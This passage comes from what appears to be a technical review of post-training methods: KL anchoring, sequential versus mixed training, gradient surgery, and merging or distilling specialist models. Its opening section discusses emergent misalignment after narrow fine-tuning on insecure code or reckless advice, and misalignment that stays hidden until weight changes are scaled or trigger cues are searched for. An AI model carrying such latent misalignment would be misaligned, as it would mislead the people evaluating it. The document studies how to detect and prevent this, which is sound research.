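Ordinary data worked better when used after the narrow fine-tuning than when mixed into it. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary examples gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions under the Python prompt. The low rates that *In-Training Defenses* reports for mixed-in data may understate the remaining misalignment, because its general questions contain few cues from the legal, medical or security data.

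A KL penalty can also hide misalignment, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test one. Some of the models that Soligo and colleagues trained with a weak penalty gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning, which made broad misalignment appear. With a stronger penalty, scaling did not reveal misalignment. Soligo and colleagues did not search for cues that trigger misalignment, as Dubiński and colleagues did, so that test could still find some in an anchored model.

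### When the new behaviour should spread

In all these comparisons, the ideal model confines the new behaviour to one domain. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inoculation Adapters* that this standard favours any method that limits all generalisation. Developers usually want a useful new behaviour to generalise, and want to prevent only the harmful part from doing so.

Their experiments therefore teach two traits at once. In one, a model is trained on reckless advice in French about extreme sports, and the goal is for it to answer in French everywhere without becoming misaligned. Across nine such experiments, a KL penalty on neutral chat had the worst average result of four established methods, even using the best of three penalty strengths for each experiment. The confidence intervals are wide, and mixing in other data was not among the methods.

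The French example shows why the anchor works poorly. The original model answers English prompts in English, so a penalty on those prompts discourages French along with misalignment. Mixing in English answers would have the same drawback. Computing the penalty on conversations already in French might avoid it, because the original model answers those in French and with the values worth keeping.

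## Several new objectives in post-training: together, in sequence or through separate specialists

After pretraining, a commercial model still has to learn skills and behaviors such as mathematics, coding, conversation and refusing dangerous requests. The developer can teach these one after another, anchoring each stage to the model from the previous stage. They can also mix all the data into one stage, or train a separate specialist for each objective and combine the specialists afterwards. The choice between anchored and joint training comes up again within post-training, where trying both takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

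### A theorem about training in sequence

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proves that training in sequence can end at a poor compromise no matter how long it runs. In their setting, a model first learns from preference pairs with DPO and then imitates example answers with SFT. The DPO loss includes a reference policy, but the SFT stage has no anchor.

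The theorem assumes a simplified language model, in which every possible answer has a fixed list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them. A real network works this way if the developer trains only its last layer. Both losses are convex for such a model. The theorem also requires that the features are bounded and that both stages run for the same number of steps, $T$.

Fernando and colleagues measure success by a weighted sum of the two losses, with weight $\lambda$ on preferences and $1-\lambda$ on SFT. The *gap* is the difference between this sum at the end of training and its lowest possible value. By the theorem, for some datasets the expected gap stays above some fixed positive number for every sufficiently large $T$.

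Their proof uses a model with a single weight, $\theta$, one preference pair and one example answer. The losses are

$$L_{\text{pref}}=\ln\!\left(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\right),\qquad L_{\text{SFT}}=\ln\!\left(1+e^{-\theta/2}\right)$$

The preference loss falls as $\theta$ decreases, and the SFT loss falls as $\theta$ increases.

| Point in training | $\theta$ | Preference loss | SFT loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
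| Start | 0 | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
| Partway through the preference stage | −10 | 0.69 | 5.01 | 2.85 |
| Best compromise with equal weights | −5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| After the SFT stage | 0 or higher | 5.01 or more | 0.69 or less | 2.85 or more |

Preference training moves $\theta$ quickly to about −10, then more slowly as its loss flattens out. SFT then pushes it back, and the proof shows that an equal number of steps returns it at least to its starting point of 0. The average loss ends at least 0.27 above the best compromise. Running both stages for longer does not help, because the second stage always has enough steps to undo the first.

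### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that bad datasets exist, and Fernando and colleagues built theirs so that the two losses would conflict. If the example answer had the same features as the preferred one, both losses would fall as $\theta$ decreased, and the second stage would move $\theta$ in the same direction as the first. They also checked two real datasets and found some inconsistency between the preferred answers and the example answers, but less than in the proof.

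In the proof's example, every value of $\theta$ is on the Pareto front, because lowering one loss always raises the other. The constant gap therefore shows that training in sequence misses the compromise the developer asked for, but the final model isn't worse on both goals. On its way back from below −10, the model passes through −5, the best compromise. The developer could reach it by stopping the second stage early, or by anchoring that stage to the model from the preference stage with the right strength. Fernando and colleagues argue that a KL penalty cannot prevent forgetting when the two stages use different data, but the theorem doesn't test this, since the stage that causes the forgetting has no penalty.

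Their joint algorithm, ALRIGHT, trains on preferences with probability $\lambda$ at each step and on example answers otherwise. Like any fixed mixture, this minimises the weighted sum on average, and under the same assumptions the gap shrinks towards zero at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. It also saves memory and time because each step computes only one of the two losses. A variant, MAXRIGHT, trains on whichever loss is further from its own best value after weighting, so it needs estimates of both best values first.

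In the tests, Llama 3 8B was trained on a dataset of human preferences and a set of instructions answered by GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with those in the preference dataset. Across three settings of $\lambda$, ALRIGHT won 86% to 88% of comparisons and training in sequence won 57% to 66%. Computing both losses at every step won 82% to 88%, but took up to 58% longer. MMLU scores ranged only from 72% to 76%, and no method scored consistently higher. This is good evidence that mixing worked better on these two datasets, but none of the sequential runs used an anchor in the SFT stage.

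### Preference training in several stages

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested anchoring each stage of training to the one before. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one kind of preference and then on another, using the model from the end of the first stage as the reference for the second. They did this for four pairs of objectives, in both orders.

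To measure what survived, they took pairs of answers from held-out data and counted how often the trained model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original model had. A score of 50% means no net change. The table shows scores for the objective that the model learned first.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
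| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, then verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions, then honest | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honest, then following instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% |

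The results range from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of nearly 3. Instruction following and honesty helped each other, probably because the same answers tend to score well on both. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness, which had a very strong training signal, held up much better after training on helpfulness than helpfulness did after training on harmlessness. The first objective stayed above 50% in every case, so it was never completely lost.

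The first stage's effect on the second objective does not reliably predict whether the second stage will damage the first objective. On HH-RLHF it would have predicted the damage, since training for helpfulness made the model less harmless. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training for helpfulness raised the harmlessness score from 50% to 73.5%, but training for harmlessness afterwards still lowered helpfulness by 10 points.

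Bhandari and colleagues found little sign that the objectives' gradients pointed in opposite directions. The average cosine similarity was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs, and they conclude that direct conflict is probably not the main cause of forgetting. I find this less persuasive because they trained about 84 million weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine only about 0.0001 above or below zero. A value of −0.007 is small but well outside that range, and its effects can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

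The study does show that using the previous stage's model as a reference did not always protect what that stage taught. DPO applies its reference only to the new preference pairs, so this is another case where the anchor was applied to the wrong prompts. The study had no jointly trained model for comparison and scored fixed answers rather than answers the model wrote, so it leaves open whether joint training would have preserved more.

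### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and chat

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* compares reinforcement learning on two subjects in sequence with reinforcement learning on a mixture of them. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,500 mathematics problems, graded by an automatic checker, and about 7,500 chat prompts, scored by a reward model. They kept the amount of training the same whether the subjects came one after the other or half and half in every batch. Their loss has no KL penalty, so the later stage in each sequence had no anchor.

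| Training | Qwen: maths | Qwen: chat | Qwen: all tests | Llama: maths | Llama: chat | Llama: all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Mixed, with gradient surgery on the whole network | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
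| Mixed, with gradient surgery on each module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

(One of the chat tests allows negative scores.)

Training in sequence caused two kinds of harm. The more familiar was forgetting, which was worse for chat than for mathematics. Llama's chat score was −0.1 when mathematics was trained last and 31.0 when chat was trained last. An earlier comparison found no such forgetting when reinforcement learning moved between mathematics, science, logic and code, but answers in those subjects are either right or wrong, whereas chat training rewards a different style of writing.

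The researchers call the other harm *rigidity*: the first stage limits how much the model gains from the next. Qwen scored 9.6 points lower on chat after training on mathematics and then chat than after training on chat alone. In the opposite order, it scored only 1.3 points below the mathematics specialist on mathematics. The researchers attribute the difference to entropy, or how varied a model's answers are. Mathematics training reduces entropy, so the model has fewer kinds of answer to try and reinforce during chat training. Chat training increases it, which helps the model explore in mathematics.

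They therefore recommend teaching chat first. That order was better overall for Qwen but much worse for Llama, so a developer would need to test both orders. For each model, the better order also scored higher than plain mixing on the average of all tests. Even when the mixture was 90% mathematics and 10% chat, Qwen did worse at mathematics than a model trained on mathematics alone.

### What gradient surgery recovers

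The two subjects' gradients often conflicted in the mixed runs, so the researchers removed the opposing parts, as PCGrad does. Doing this separately for each module, such as one layer's attention weights, raised the average over all tests by 4.5 points for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama. Correcting the whole network's gradient at once did nearly as well. When they added instruction following as a third subject, Llama averaged 27.3 with plain mixing, 30.3 with the whole-network correction and 32.6 with the per-module correction.

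Qwen gained mostly in chat, and nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Its mathematics score rose by only about a point. The 9.6-point gap from rigidity implies that the specialist scored about 48 in chat, and both forms of surgery slightly exceeded that. Gradient surgery therefore seems to have recovered the chat performance that mixing lost, at least on these tests.

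An independent test gave a less encouraging result. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on an equal mixture of mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. They compared plain mixing with modular gradient surgery, a weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.001$) and their own new method. The averages below weight the four subjects equally.

| Training | 30B: coding | 30B: average | 8B: coding | 8B: average |
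|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before it) | 33.1 | 42.8 | 17.5 | 22.4 |
| Plain mixing | 26.0 | 43.0 | 21.2 | 35.1 |
| Mixing with a KL penalty | 25.4 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 37.0 |
| Mixing with modular gradient surgery | 38.6 | 45.6 | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| One Step, One Lead | 45.3 | 48.2 | 21.7 | 37.4 |

In the larger model, plain mixing made coding worse than before training, even though a quarter of the training data was code. Gradient surgery prevented this decline, but the KL penalty did not. The ranking reversed in the smaller model, so a developer could not have known from one model which method would suit the other. There, gradient surgery halved the original coding score and did worse than plain mixing overall, while the KL penalty came close to the best average.

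Lin and colleagues think comparing gradients at a single step misses much of the interference. An update for one subject can make a token less likely, and the next update, for another subject, can make it more likely again, so the two steps partly cancel. In a small experiment with mathematics followed by chat, this backtracking had a correlation of 0.40 with the damage to mathematics, though the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.69. Gradient alignment had a weak correlation with the damage, about −0.2, whether it was measured over the whole network or by module.

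Their method gives one subject more weight at each step. It then finds tokens in that subject's answers that the previous update made less likely, and discourages the current update from making them more likely again. It had the best average score in both models, but beat the KL penalty by only 0.35 points in the smaller one. It also seems fragile, because giving all subjects equal weight while keeping the rest of the method lowered the smaller model's average to 18.2, below its score before any training.

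### One specialist for each subject

Some developers avoid these conflicts at first by training a separate model for each subject. They then combine the specialists into one model by *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, which works as follows:

1. Start from one base model and make a copy for each subject.
2. Train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own subject, producing a mathematics specialist, a coding specialist and so on.
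3. Take a new student, usually another copy of the base model, and give it a prompt from one of the subjects.
4. Let the student write an answer, then have that subject's specialist calculate how likely it would have been to write each token.
5. Update the student to make tokens more likely where the specialist gives them a higher probability than the student does, and less likely where it gives them a lower one.
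6. Repeat with prompts from all the subjects.

The specialists do not change in steps 3 to 6. The student learns from its own text, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it makes. It also gets a score for every token instead of one reward for the whole answer. Its loss is the reverse KL divergence from each subject's specialist, averaged over subjects.

This is closely related to anchored training. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, use an identity from earlier work, which for a specialist $\pi_T$ is

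$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

The left-hand side is the anchored objective with $\beta=1$, where the reward for an answer is how much more likely the specialist is to give it than the reference model is. Imitating a specialist is therefore anchored training on a reward that the specialist defines.

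Each prompt has only one teacher, but the subjects can still interfere through the student's shared weights. Tian and colleagues found that a student distilled on both mathematics and coding generally matched or beat one distilled on a single subject. When they paired medicine with either subject, the student's medical scores fell below those of a student distilled on medicine alone, and a larger share of the network's layers had conflicting gradients.

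To address this, they have the other specialist teacher evaluate the same answer. The student gets a stronger correction where both teachers would change a token's probability in the same direction, and a weaker one where the teachers disagree. The method also removes part of either teacher's gradient when it opposes the other's. It raised medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 points over ordinary multi-teacher distillation.

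### Merging before distilling

Distillation may not even be the best way to combine specialists. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, show that when the specialists' weights are close together, the distillation loss is approximately

$$\frac12\sum_d p_d\,(\theta-\theta_d)^{\top}F_d\,(\theta-\theta_d)$$

where $\theta_d$ is the specialist for subject $d$, $p_d$ is that subject's share of the prompts and $F_d$ is its Fisher information. Each term is a weight anchor of the kind that elastic weight consolidation approximates, so the student has several references at once. The minimum is an average of the specialists, weighted by how sensitive each one is to each direction of change. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is 1 in the mathematics specialist and 0 in the coding specialist, and the mathematics outputs are nine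 times as sensitive to it. With equal shares of prompts, the best value is 0.9.

The full calculation is too large to do for a language model, so Liu and colleagues added a fraction of each specialist's weight changes to the base model, choosing the fractions to keep the largest loss in any subject as small as possible. For a 3-billion-parameter model, they used about 60% of the changes from the mathematics specialist, 62% from coding and 80% from instruction following.

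| Model | Maths | Coding | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.5 | 17.1 | 42.5 | 25.4 |
| The right specialist for every prompt | 27.2 | 26.3 | 53.5 | 35.7 |
| Multi-teacher distillation, 600 steps | 24.5 | 21.2 | 47.1 | 30.9 |
| Merged model, no further training | 23.9 | 24.1 | 49.6 | 32.5 |
| Merged model, then distillation on all subjects | 24.0 | 21.4 | 47.4 | 30.9 |
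| Merged model plus an eighth of a further maths update | 23.9 | 24.6 | 50.5 | 33.0 |

Merging the specialists required no further training, yet it beat 600 steps of distillation. On a second pair of specialists, based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, merging scored 53.3, compared with 52.5 for ordinary distillation and 53.8 for a stronger version of distillation. No single model in the table matches the separate specialists, so a developer who can run all three and send each prompt to the right one still gets the best results.

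### A tight anchor that did not protect coding

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of continuing distillation on all three subjects, starting from the merged model. One added a KL penalty towards the merged model, which held the estimated drift to about 0.0014 nats per token. The coding score still fell from 24.1 to 21.2 within 20 steps, and the overall average fell from 32.5 to 31.3.

They attribute this to interference between the subjects. The KL penalty limits how much the model's outputs change in total, but it does not distinguish changes that harm coding from changes that don't matter. They think the damage is in the weights, not in the distance between output distributions, because coding got worse even when the student stayed within 0.001 nats per token of the coding specialist.

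The first part of this explanation is convincing, but the second can't be quite right. A coding score depends only on what the model writes, so the model's outputs on coding problems must have changed. The per-token figure makes that change look smaller than it is. The merged model's answers on one of the coding tests averaged 615 tokens, so 0.0014 nats per token adds up to 0.86 nats per answer. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of that size allows the success rate to change by as much as 66 percentage points. A fall of 2.9 points requires a divergence of only about 0.002 nats over the whole answer.

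A program can also fail because of one wrong character, and a change in the few tokens that decide whether the code runs barely affects an average over hundreds. The result is consistent with the theory of anchors, but it weakens the idea that a small KL divergence on the training prompts predicts little forgetting. A developer would need to test coding directly, or use an anchor that gives more weight to the tokens that success depends on.

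Liu and colleagues' solution was to stop training all the subjects together. They estimated how much of each specialist's behaviour the merge had failed to recover, relative to how far that specialist had moved from the base model. Mathematics had the largest shortfall, so they trained a separate copy of the merged model on mathematics alone and added an eighth of the weight changes back. Adding the whole update lowered the average from 32.5 to 31.8, while adding an eighth raised it to 33.0. Mathematics improved by only 0.07 points, compared with 0.54 for coding and 0.92 for instruction following, so some of the improvement may be chance. There is stronger evidence that a large update for one subject harmed the other two, even though neither was included in the training.
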